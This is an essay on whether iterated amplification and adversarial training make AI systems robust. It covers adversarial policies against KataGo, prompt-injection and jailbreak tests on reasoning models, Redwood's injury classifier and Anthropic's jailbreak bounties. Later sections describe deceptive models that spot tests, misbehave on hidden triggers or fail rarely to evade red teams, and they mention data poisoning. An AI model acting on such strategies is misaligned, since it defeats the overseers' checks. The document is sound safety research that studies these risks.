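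Corrigibility may also be hard to learn in small pieces. Wei Dai won the largest award in Christiano's contest, $5,000, for points about this difficulty. Splitting a conversation into pieces protects each member from manipulation, but if a person can recognise manipulation only by seeing the whole conversation, no member will notice it. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano himself lists the possibility that some important parts of cognition are too big to learn safely from a human and yet can't safely be decomposed.

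A group of corrigible agents may not be corrigible. Even if no member ever sees an attack, the group may do something that none of its members would choose. In Christiano's example, every step looks innocent. One member asks what the user wants and gets back a description of the user's values. Another asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Together they have built a system that pursues its own estimate of the user's values, when it was supposed to keep the user in control. Christiano concludes that the people in the scheme would need to understand which kinds of optimisation cause this, and that being sensible isn't enough. Ideas can also spread among the members, and the ones that spread best might come to steer the group.

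Another entrant, eric_langlois, won $3,000 for an argument that the group stays vulnerable even if its members are secure. The system of questions and answers is *Turing complete*, meaning that its simple steps can be arranged to carry out any computation. A hostile input could therefore encode a program that the group might run while each member handled a harmless-looking fragment. This is hard to prevent because computing systems tend to become Turing complete by accident. In software, attackers have long assembled malicious programs from pieces of legitimate code that they can't alter. William Saunders added that showing each member less information may make it harder for the group to recognise such an input, so the group may lose as much security as its members gain.

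To illustrate his doubts about the tree, Yudkowsky asks how a vast organisation could invent an advanced method for training neural networks if each worker lasted only one day, long enough to learn some algebra. The method takes a real understanding of calculus, so he doesn't see how the workers could invent it unless they were blindly operating a larger mind that understood what they did not. Their good intentions would then not control what that mind did. Christiano replies that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, which he hopes to keep out at every step. He thinks he and Yudkowsky disagree about how far thinking can be divided up, and that the way to settle this is to test simple tasks on which they expect different results.

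## How robust tested amplified systems have proved: Go programs and reasoning models

The best evidence on whether amplification makes a system robust comes from similar systems, because the 2018 experiments on amplification didn't test for rare failures. The closest are programs that play the board game Go. They have gone through many rounds of a similar loop, and researchers have trained opponents specifically to beat them. Language models that reason before they answer are less similar, but they handle open-ended tasks, which Go programs don't.

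### Tree search as amplification

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, trains in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. Given a position, its neural network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before it plays, KataGo uses the network to run a tree search. It follows a promising line of moves and replies, evaluates the position at the end with the network, and uses the result to choose which line to follow next. Each pass through this process is called a *visit*. After a few thousand visits, the search has usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choice of move and the winner of the game.

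AlphaGo Zero's search amplifies its network by combining many calls to it. Training distils the result into one fast network, which guides the next search. Christiano compared this process to iterated amplification in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), and suggested that researchers could test a candidate solution by putting it into the AlphaGo Zero architecture. A reader replied that plain supervised training on the search results isn't safe, and that making distillation safe looked like the hardest part of the scheme.

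The comparison has limits, because Go needs no human judge. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described the ambition as superhuman performance with no human input. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, pointed out that people often measure a Go program on a single axis, without distinguishing its alignment from its capability. Go can therefore show whether a system that has trained on its own amplified play for years still fails badly on some inputs, but not whether a system keeps the right goal through many rounds.

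Go ought to be an easy case for robustness, because the program is far better than any human, an opponent can only make legal moves, and it trains entirely by playing against an opponent trying to win.

### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a network solely to beat KataGo. This adversary had *grey-box* access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The adversary started from random weights, played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. During its tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers started it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

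The first successful adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

So they ran the attack again on the patched program. This time the adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. Training this *cyclic* adversary took about 14% of the compute that had gone into KataGo. It also beat the unpatched program:

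| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and at ten million visits one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps, but it is hard to tell how much at very high visit counts, because a 72% win rate over 50 games is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 84%.

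The adversary is weak at Go and loses to human amateurs. In the games it won against KataGo, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often didn't show that it was losing until one move before the capture.

The weakness also transferred to other programs. Without any retraining, the adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But one of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several more programs.

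### Why the loop never fixed it

An idealised form of self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's self-play did not reach such a strategy, probably because it rarely produced the positions in which KataGo could be exploited.

KataGo's developer explained the problem in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later research by FAR.AI. Ordinary races between groups of stones come up constantly in self-play, so the network learns them well. Cyclic groups are rare, and what the network learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over to them. A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* estimated that large, vulnerable cycles arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so a simpler and slightly wrong rule for judging whether a group is safe would work more than 99.9% of the time. They were over 70% confident that this was roughly what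 had happened.

If the estimate is right, losing every one of those games would lower a network's win rate in training by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Its average-case performance would still be excellent, but an adversary could trigger the failure in nearly every game.

Search doesn't remove the problem because it uses the same network to evaluate the end of each line. A search with ten million visits calls one set of weights ten million times, so the errors are far from independent. Voting among identical copies fails for the same reason, since one input can trigger the same error in every copy. Presumably the search gets the position right only when it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture, where the rules determine the result and the network's evaluation is no longer needed.

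### Attempts to defend it

In December 2022, the developer of KataGo began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from cyclic positions. This was enough to stop the existing adversary, which won none of 50 games against a later network, even though that network used very little search. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary about 50% more training, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

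Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on newer networks and added two of their own. In one, an adversary trained against KataGo and KataGo then trained against the adversary, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small local patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which might not share the blind spot. They judged each defence by training a new adversary against the finished program.

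| Defence | New adversary | KataGo's visits | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
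| Nine-round arms race | Same as the row above | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

More search still weakened these attacks. *Beyond the Board* reports that the cyclic adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network, but only 27% when the network used 65,536 visits.

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then prevents it from recapturing. KataGo's developer found that the network's outputs didn't change when he changed the repetition rule. In almost every position, the rule makes no difference, so the network seems not to have learned the one shape where the rule decides the game. This mistake plays out in only two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than the mistake that the cyclic attack exploits.

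In the arms race, each hardened KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained against, given 256 visits. But it rarely reached 100%, even against opponents with a weak and bizarre style of play. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games against the defended program at 512 visits, using less than 5% of that program's training compute. It used another variation on the ring, and humans find all the variations about equally easy to handle.

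The transformer result rules out the obvious architectural explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program that only plays opponents with its own strength and way of reasoning has little incentive to explore. Training against an opponent rewarded for finding failures may work better. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that language models' resistance to held-out attacks rose roughly steadily when they trained alongside such an attacker.

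The arms race did give some protection, since the separately trained adversary stopped improving at a 4% win rate against 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any *fixed* attack takes little compute, and they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a fully robust program. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. They also suggest training against populations of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while someone attacks it.

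Two studies tested agents in other games. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), card-game agents that were closely matched head to head differed by 28 points against a learner trained to exploit them. The paper attributes the difference to the more robust agent's search, but it made only one such run per defence. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied self-play agents in small games, mostly poker variants, under an adversary that removes some of their available actions. The agents did not recover with further training. Within one family of poker games, strategically chosen removals were 2.2 times as damaging as random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times in one with 5,531. This second study is weaker evidence about KataGo, whose opponents have to win by playing and cannot remove its available actions.

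### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and it usually answers better when it can write more of them. This is amplification in a loose sense, because one network gains ability from many calls to itself, but no human takes part and the task is not divided among separate copies. The experiments below mostly vary the amount of reasoning and keep the weights fixed, so they test amplification without another round of distillation.

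*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without training the models against them. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage written by the attacker. The attacker wanted it to answer 42, one more than the right answer, or seven times the right answer. Some attacks filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. Others used a second model, which had up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure.

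For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the researchers hid instructions in a web page that the model had to read. With the times-seven goal, however, the success rate rose at first, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to work out what the attacker wanted.

More reasoning did little to protect the models against requests for help with harmful activities. The attacking program removed the obvious bad intent and asked for general information on the same subject, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of compute. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the task's ambiguity, since an answer to the reworded question may not break the rules at all. This is a fair point about the benchmark, but it also means that the strong results hold where the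 rule is clear and the model already knows it. An agent trained by iterated amplification would have to avoid whatever a competent overseer would call a catastrophe, and nobody has written down what that includes.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with the three levels in between all close to 16. Each average rests on 20 successful attacks, so the difference between the extremes is only about two standard errors if the attempts were independent. Taken at face value, reasoning roughly halved the attacker's chance per attempt, from 9% to 4.4%. Someone who makes a hundred attempts would still succeed with probability

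1 − (1 − 0.044)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

An attacker can also target the model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made the model reason less, which left o1-mini in particular easier to attack. Developers can at least monitor for suspiciously short reasoning.

### Where longer reasoning doesn't help

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the exercise on 12 open models. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a limit or adding the word "Wait" to keep it going. When the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, one model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 75% of the stray instructions planted in its input, up from about 35%. It kept a secret in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from about 60%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

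These figures count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning as well, the trend reversed. Another model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. The explanation is simple. If every token has at least a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token in a chain of length L is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

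With p at one in 10,000, that is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

Wu and colleagues stress that whether a bad token in the reasoning is dangerous depends on the attacker's goal. The danger is greater if the model calls outside tools while it reasons, because an intermediate step can then do harm before the model gives a final answer. Similarly, hiding the question tree in iterated amplification from outsiders would not stop a bad answer from spreading through the tree.

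Other tests suggest that the benefit of extra reasoning depends on what the network has already learned. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that it helps most when the model is fairly robust to begin with, for instance from training on attacked data. The paper proposes that reasoning works by recombining familiar pieces, so it helps more when the pieces of an attack resemble the training data. In *Strong but Brittle* (2025), raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models gave no additional protection against the attacks tested.

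The result most relevant to malign failure comes from *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which poisoned a model's training data to plant particular behaviours. One of these, inserting advertisements, appeared about 80% of the time however long the model reasoned. The success rate of another, a conceptual error, fell by 12% as the reasoning grew from 512 to 2,048 tokens, then rose again from 4,096 as further reasoning led the model back to the mistake. The planted behaviours are crude, but they show that much longer reasoning does not necessarily overcome a tendency built into a model's weights.

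### What follows for iterated amplification

Amplification seems unlikely to bring robustness by itself. It does correct some errors. Search mostly fixes the gift blunder, and reasoning helps a model follow a clear instruction under attack. In both cases, the network can already recognise the error if it takes a few more steps. Where the network's evaluation is wrong, as with the cyclic groups, the amplified system makes the same error but takes more time and computation to do so. Distillation then passes the error on, because search and training rarely reach the positions that would expose it.

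Most of the gains increase the effort an attack takes, and an attacker will choose the method that takes the least. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured the computation that two attacks needed to reach a given level of risk. Moving from a model with half a billion parameters to one with seven billion multiplied that computation by 19.8 for one attack, but only by 2.7 for the other. The second attack needed less computation on the smaller model too, so an attacker free to choose between them would need 2.7 times as much computation against the larger model.

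Christiano's scheme adds an overseer that searches each new model for malign behaviour, which KataGo's original training lacked. This would make adversarial search part of training. The arms race in Go is a rough test of that idea. Adversarial training worked against every attack that came up in training, but failed against new ones that a human would barely distinguish from the old.

A defender of amplification can reply that losing a game of Go is a benign failure. KataGo was still playing to win but misjudged a position, and Christiano has never claimed that amplification would prevent misjudgements. This is a strong reply. FAR.AI, whose researchers worked on both KataGo studies, accepts in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that incompetence is one of the main reasons current systems are exploitable, and that an aligned system with such weaknesses would not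 necessarily be dangerous, especially if it could improve itself and repair them.

But FAR.AI is more worried about weaknesses in systems that help to train or check other systems, and every model trained in iterated amplification goes on to do this. A benign failure in an overseer can let a malign model through. KataGo's failure would be particularly bad in an overseer, because KataGo was over 99% confident of winning for most of the games it lost, and its own estimate would have given no one a reason to look more closely.

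## Adversarial training on inputs

In adversarial training, an *adversary*, which may be a person or a program, looks for inputs on which the model fails, and the model then trains on those inputs. The arms race in Go was one example.

### Training on the worst input

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss L(θ, x, y) over inputs x with correct answers y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each input with the loss on the worst altered version of it:

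min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here δ is the adversary's alteration and S is the set of alterations it may make. In their experiments x was an image, and S allowed a slight change to every pixel. The inner maximum is the adversary's problem, and the outer minimum is the developer's. The training loop tackles them in turn:

1. Take a batch of images from the training data.
2. For each image, start from a random alteration in S. Repeatedly nudge every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, and pull the result back whenever it leaves S.
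3. Update the model on the altered images, with their original correct labels.
4. Go on to the next batch, attacking the updated model this time.

If the objective fell to zero, no method would let the adversary fool the network on a typical image. This holds only if step 2 finds the true maximum, and it may stop at a local peak. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images and found peaks of about the same height. They conjectured that no attack relying on the same gradient information would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks could still exist. A rare catastrophe might be such a peak.

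The objective is also still an average over images. Suppose the loss is 1 if some permitted alteration of an image causes a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. An objective value of 0.001 would then mean that the adversary can cause a catastrophe by altering one image in a thousand.

Under the strongest attacks tested in 2017, the best networks classified about 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of small colour photographs correctly. That was a large improvement on undefended networks, but those error rates are too high for an agent whose mistakes can't be undone.

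### A red team before every episode

A catastrophic input doesn't have to resemble any training example, so an adversary looking for catastrophes needs much more freedom than one that alters pixels. Christiano's version is a game between the agent A and an adversary B, the "red team". They take turns to move, with B playing the part of the environment and so choosing everything that A observes. Before each real episode, the developers run this procedure:

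1. Set a counter to zero.
2. Let A and B play a game, and show the transcript to the judge.
3. If the judge calls it catastrophic, add it to A's training data with a reward of −1 and to B's with a reward of +1. Return to step 1.
4. If not, give B a reward of −1 and add one to the counter.
5. Play again until the counter reaches N, then let A act in the real world for one episode.

The game replaces the exhaustive search through possible environments. B also learns as it plays. Once A can handle one kind of trap, B has to invent another to earn its reward.

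An amplified overseer could act as both the judge and the adversary, B. Christiano already intends it to be the judge. He thinks safety researchers have been pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined models much smarter than their overseers. If the overseer also acted as B, many copies of the previous model could divide up the search, which would make the adversary stronger without changing its task.

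However, the two roles are not independent. B earns a reward only for transcripts that the judge calls catastrophic, so even a stronger B would have no incentive to look for a kind of harm that the judge doesn't recognise.

The game might also fail to converge. The proof that the corrections eventually stop assumes an exhaustive search, so it doesn't cover a learned adversary. Training might take far too long, or settle on parameters that still lose to B, since the loss of a neural network isn't convex. Suppose that N is 1,000, that B wins 1% of games, and that A has stopped improving. The average number of games before a clean run of 1,000 is then

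(0.99⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1) / 0.01 ≈ 2.3 million.

Christiano considers convergence an important research problem, but he thinks the method is much more likely to fail because the adversary misses something.

### What an unsuccessful search leaves open

If B wins one game in a thousand, A still has a 37% chance of playing the first thousand games without a loss. More games would expose that weakness. A failure that B would never find in any practical number of games is a harder problem.

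Christiano illustrates this with an imaginary model whose Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year is about 31.5 million seconds, which lies between 2²⁴ (16.8 million) and 2²⁵ (33.6 million), so a year of searching finds 24 failures. A thousand times more computation is equivalent to about 31.5 billion seconds of searching, which lies between 2³⁴ and 2³⁵, so the adversary finds 34 failures, only ten more.

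Suppose that developers fix the first 24 failures and run a million copies of the model for a year. If the copies found failures as efficiently as the adversary did, they would reach number 44, including 20 that the developers never saw. That assumption is probably too pessimistic for most deployments, because inputs usually aren't chosen to make the model fail. But Christiano expects the world to be many times more complex than any training procedure, and therefore to contain kinds of failure that no adversary thought of.

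The 2ᴺ curve is hypothetical, and nobody knows how quickly real failures become harder to find. Developers would have trouble learning this from the search, because after the 24th failure the adversary would find nothing for months whether or not any failures remained.

### Redwood's injury experiment

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried adversarial training against a stand-in for catastrophe, in a project that Christiano proposed. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which was not allowed to introduce a new injury to any character. A smaller network, the classifier, estimated the probability that a proposed sentence would do so, and the system kept generating sentences until the classifier accepted one. An injurious sentence that the classifier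 accepted counted as a "catastrophe".

The researchers chose a task that needs human judges because they expected that recognising real catastrophes would need them too. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, explained that anyone with a program that could reliably recognise injuries should use it as the classifier.

The team trained a first classifier on about 166,000 labelled snippets, then attacked it in three ways and retrained it on the results of each:

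- Contractors wrote snippets by hand on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they thought it injurious and the score was below 5%.
- GPT-3 rewrote the successful snippets in different words, and human labellers checked the ones that the classifier accepted.
- Contractors rewrote injurious snippets with the help of a tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the score and listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most.

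After training, contractors needed about twice as long to find a failure. The table gives the average time in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Contractors' method | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

The final classifier also caught most of the examples written against its predecessors. Examples that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as well, so most of its remaining failures were old ones that nobody had found yet. In this experiment, fixing some failures didn't create many others, which is mildly encouraging about convergence.

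Performance on ordinary stories did not measurably improve. Of 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 contained injuries, and the first and last classifiers each missed two. With so few misses, this test could hardly have shown an improvement. The developers had also accidentally trained the story-writing model mostly on stories about one teenage spy, so the test may have covered a narrow range of injuries.

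Most of the system's reliability came from rejecting any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious, which ruled out over half of the sentences proposed. Readers still preferred the filtered sentence 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. But a story can continue in many acceptable ways. In the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan pointed out that winning a game of Go requires much more precise choices. Ziegler agreed, and guessed that a filter this cautious would greatly reduce performance on such tasks.

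### Redwood's reassessment

Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injurious sentence. In a later post, they wrote that they had fallen well short and that their first announcement had been too positive. One of the researchers had since used the tool to write, in about 40 minutes, a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough for the system to accept it.

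Ziegler's team attributed the classifier's failures partly to their own choices. They had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the sentence injurious, so contractors wrote borderline cases, such as a vague hint that someone had died the day before. The classifier therefore got little training on the kind of blatant injuries it later missed. The team also updated the model only once while contractors were using the tool, so contractors could repeat tricks that worked. The classifier was also small, and even with a 50% threshold, it accepted over 99% of the tool-assisted examples held back for validation.

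They thought the task was a poor model of the danger. The classifier let injuries through because it didn't understand the text, which is a benign failure. A bigger network would probably have made fewer of these mistakes without teaching much about malign failures. They would now choose a task where causing a catastrophe takes skill, so that a competent model could avoid one simply by not attempting it. Christiano acknowledged the same weakness, but estimated that it made the project perhaps half as useful, and nowhere near a hundred times less useful.

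A commenter on the first announcement had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude. He wrote that several doublings might amount to real safety, but that the first is probably the easiest. Raising the time from 13 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about 13 doublings. Ziegler's team replied that they had made more progress on attack than on defence, but did not consider this wholly bad because adversarial training needs strong attacks.

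The experiment is weak evidence against adversarial training in general. The researchers say poor training choices could explain the result, so they don't claim to have shown that the method fails. The experiment does show that a modest effort at adversarial training can make attacks twice as hard and still leave blatant failures that a researcher can find within an hour.

### Inputs that give themselves away

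Ziegler's team suspected that much of the measured gain was spurious. The classifier may have learned to recognise signs of the contractors' writing and to flag text more readily only when those signs were present. The team expected more rounds of training to help, because the adversaries would eventually have to write examples that looked just like ordinary stories.

For a capable agent, this could be a much bigger problem. If a malign agent can tell a test from reality, it has a reason to behave well in every test, and the red team will find nothing. It doesn't even have to tell them apart reliably. If it misbehaves only when it's almost certain that a situation is real, then mistaking reality for a test costs it no more than an opportunity. The adversary has to get every detail right. Suppose that an episode contains 5,000 details and that each has a one in a thousand chance of giving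 the fake away. The chance that none does is

0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

Ziegler connected Redwood's two measurements to two strategies that such an agent might use. The agent could wait for a clear sign that it is no longer in training. The time needed to find an adversarial example roughly measures how hard such a sign is to produce. Or the agent could fail at random, so rarely that testing would probably miss it. The relevant measure for this strategy is the error rate on ordinary stories. An agent that fails once in ten million decisions has about a 90% chance of passing a million tests, but it would fail about a hundred times over a billion decisions in deployment.

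Filan suggested a third strategy, in which the agent steers the world into a situation it never encountered in training and misbehaves only there. Ziegler answered that the steering would already be unacceptable and that the overseer should be able to catch it, so the defense again depends on the overseer's judgment.

Some triggers are easy for a model to check and almost impossible for an adversary to produce. Filan quoted an example from the Redwood paper in which a model misbehaves whenever the SHA-256 hash of its input begins with 80 zero bits. The adversary in the example learns of the trigger by inspecting the model's weights, but still has to find an input that sets it off. A hash is a fixed scrambling of the input that takes almost no time to compute, but the only known way to get a particular result is to keep guessing inputs. About one input in 10²⁴ would work, so an adversary making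 a billion guesses a second would need around 38 million years to find one.

Christiano suggests making inputs easier to fake by distorting them or making them more abstract. For instance, an adversary has much less to invent if the agent reads a short description of a room than if it watches a video of the room. But this also removes information the agent might need to do its job.

### Safeguards on language models since 2025

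Redwood used its classifier in a toy setting. Anthropic, an AI company, has added classifiers of the same general kind to its commercial language models to prevent them from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The main worry is a *universal jailbreak*, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a domain.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. One classifier read the user's request, and another read the model's answer as it appeared and could stop it partway. The developers wrote a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content, and a language model generated training examples from them. The classifiers also trained on new attacks that a language model wrote from descriptions of known ones. This procedure is milder than Christiano's game because the attacking model did not learn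 from its successes against the current classifier.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, as estimated from usage logs. They extracted some harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success was due to a fault in the surrounding software that training on adversarial text could not have fixed. The software sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

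The prototype also refused many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues later trained a more practical version, which refused over 95% of attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate for real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a bug bounty on the first-generation system turned up one universal jailbreak.

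In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked that design again and compared it with replacements. They used eight forbidden questions and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five.

| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
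| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |

The second system had about half as many vulnerabilities per query as the first. This estimate is based on only two discoveries, and if they were independent, the true rate could be from about 0.001 to 0.032 per thousand queries, a range that includes the first system's rate of 0.019. The increase from 27 to 100 hours is more striking, but the 100-hour figure comes from a single attack.

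Cunningham and colleagues got this improvement by giving their ordinary request classifier the answer as well as the request, not by training it on more attacks. Adversaries had exposed a weakness in the old design, and the added input fixed it.

Participants in the bounty for the two-stage system sent 569,000 queries and found no universal jailbreak. Expert attackers outside the programme then found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. A developer who had relied on the bounty would have believed that none existed.

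The final system adds a detector that reads the guarded model's internal activity. The system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed about a fortieth of the computation of the single-classifier system. It was the most robust of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of attacks. But 1,700 people could match that total in about an hour, and a widely used model has many more users than that.

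Adaptive attackers, who design their attacks around a defence they know about, have defeated many published defences. Anthropic says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

These safeguards have made a widely used product much harder to attack. But they have to meet an easier standard than Christiano's agent, which must avoid even one catastrophe. The developers can write down most of what they want to forbid, and they don't count an attack as successful if it gets only one answer out of eight.

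### Can anyone know that the search was complete?

Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, objected that developers would have to find every way an agent could fail, because any one they missed could lead to a catastrophe. He thought an adversary with enough extra information might plausibly find them all, but he saw no way for developers to know that it had. He thought Christiano wanted a strong argument that worst-case performance would be good.

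Christiano hopes to make the adversary's task easier, so that it can find failures that would take much longer to arise in the world. Interpretability could help the adversary see where to look, and formal verification could guide its search. Researchers might also let the adversary alter the model's internal states as well as its inputs.

Developers could also widen the definition of a catastrophe, so that the adversary succeeds if it gets the model to think in a way that might lead to disaster under other circumstances. After Redwood's project, Ziegler similarly wished that his team had trained the classifier on a wide definition of injury and tested it on a narrower one, to leave a margin of safety.

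In the imaginary model, these changes could achieve much more than extra computation. Suppose they reduced the time needed to find the Nth failure from 2ᴺ to 1.1ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then find 181 failures instead of 24. But Shah's objection would apply to the 182nd failure just as it did to the 25th. An easier search makes a remaining failure less likely, but developers would still need a separate reason to think that none remained.

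It's also unclear what developers should do when they find a failure. Christiano warns that a model trained on the failure may overfit, learning to avoid that example without losing the tendency behind it. The adversary would then stop finding failures although the danger remained. In some cases it may be better to treat the failure as a warning and change the training method instead. Developers need to look for failures in either case, and Christiano would like AI companies to have large departments dedicated to this. He thinks this would make things harder for a deceptive model but would not be enough on its own to show that a model is safe.

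## Adversarial training on internal states

An adversary can often describe a dangerous situation without being able to fake it. "The model sees proof that nobody is supervising it" takes one line to write, but a fake proof would have to convince a capable model. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gives an example much like Redwood's hash trigger. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number that nobody had factored when he wrote. A model could behave well until it sees the two factors. No adversary could have supplied them, but someone may well publish them one day.

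### Describing an input instead of building it

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) proposes a method that develops an idea of Christiano's. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary supplies only a description, called a *pseudo-input*, of a set of inputs. The overseer estimates how likely the model is to meet an input that fits the description, and how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe if it does.

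Christiano wanted a model to be able to behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs without much difficulty, and the adversary to easily find one on which the model fails, if any exists. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a fair description, but "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is not, because no model could behave acceptably on them.

It's awkward to write rules that exclude every unfair description, so Hubinger weights each one by its probability. The penalty on a model M is

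L(M) = P(α(x)) × P(C(M, x) | α(x)).

Here x is an input that M might receive in deployment, α is the adversary's description, and α(x) means that x fits that description. C(M, x) means that M acts catastrophically on x, not counting honest mistakes. P is the overseer's estimate, which the developers get by asking Amplify(M). Amplify(M) also serves as the adversary, and the developers train M to reduce the penalty.

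Suppose α is "the input contains convincing proof that nobody is watching". The overseer thinks that one input in 10,000 fits, and that M would act catastrophically on 20% of those. The penalty is

10⁻⁴ × 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻⁵,

or 20 expected catastrophes per million inputs. Training then cuts the 20% to 0.01%, so the penalty falls to 10⁻⁸. Now the adversary does better with "the user asks the model to manage a bank account", if that fits 1% of inputs and M fails on one in 100,000 of them, since 10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷. The unfair description has a conditional probability of 1, but if the overseer thinks only one input in 10¹² fits it, the adversary has little reason to choose it.

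The penalty is the probability that an input both fits the description and causes a catastrophe, so it can understate the total risk. If a model M has a thousand unrelated triggers, each adding 10⁻⁸ to the probability of catastrophe, the total risk is 10⁻⁵, but the penalty for a description of any one trigger is only 10⁻⁸. The adversary may instead propose "any input on which M acts catastrophically", which covers every trigger but leaves the overseer to estimate the total risk without the adversary's help.

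### What the overseer has to know

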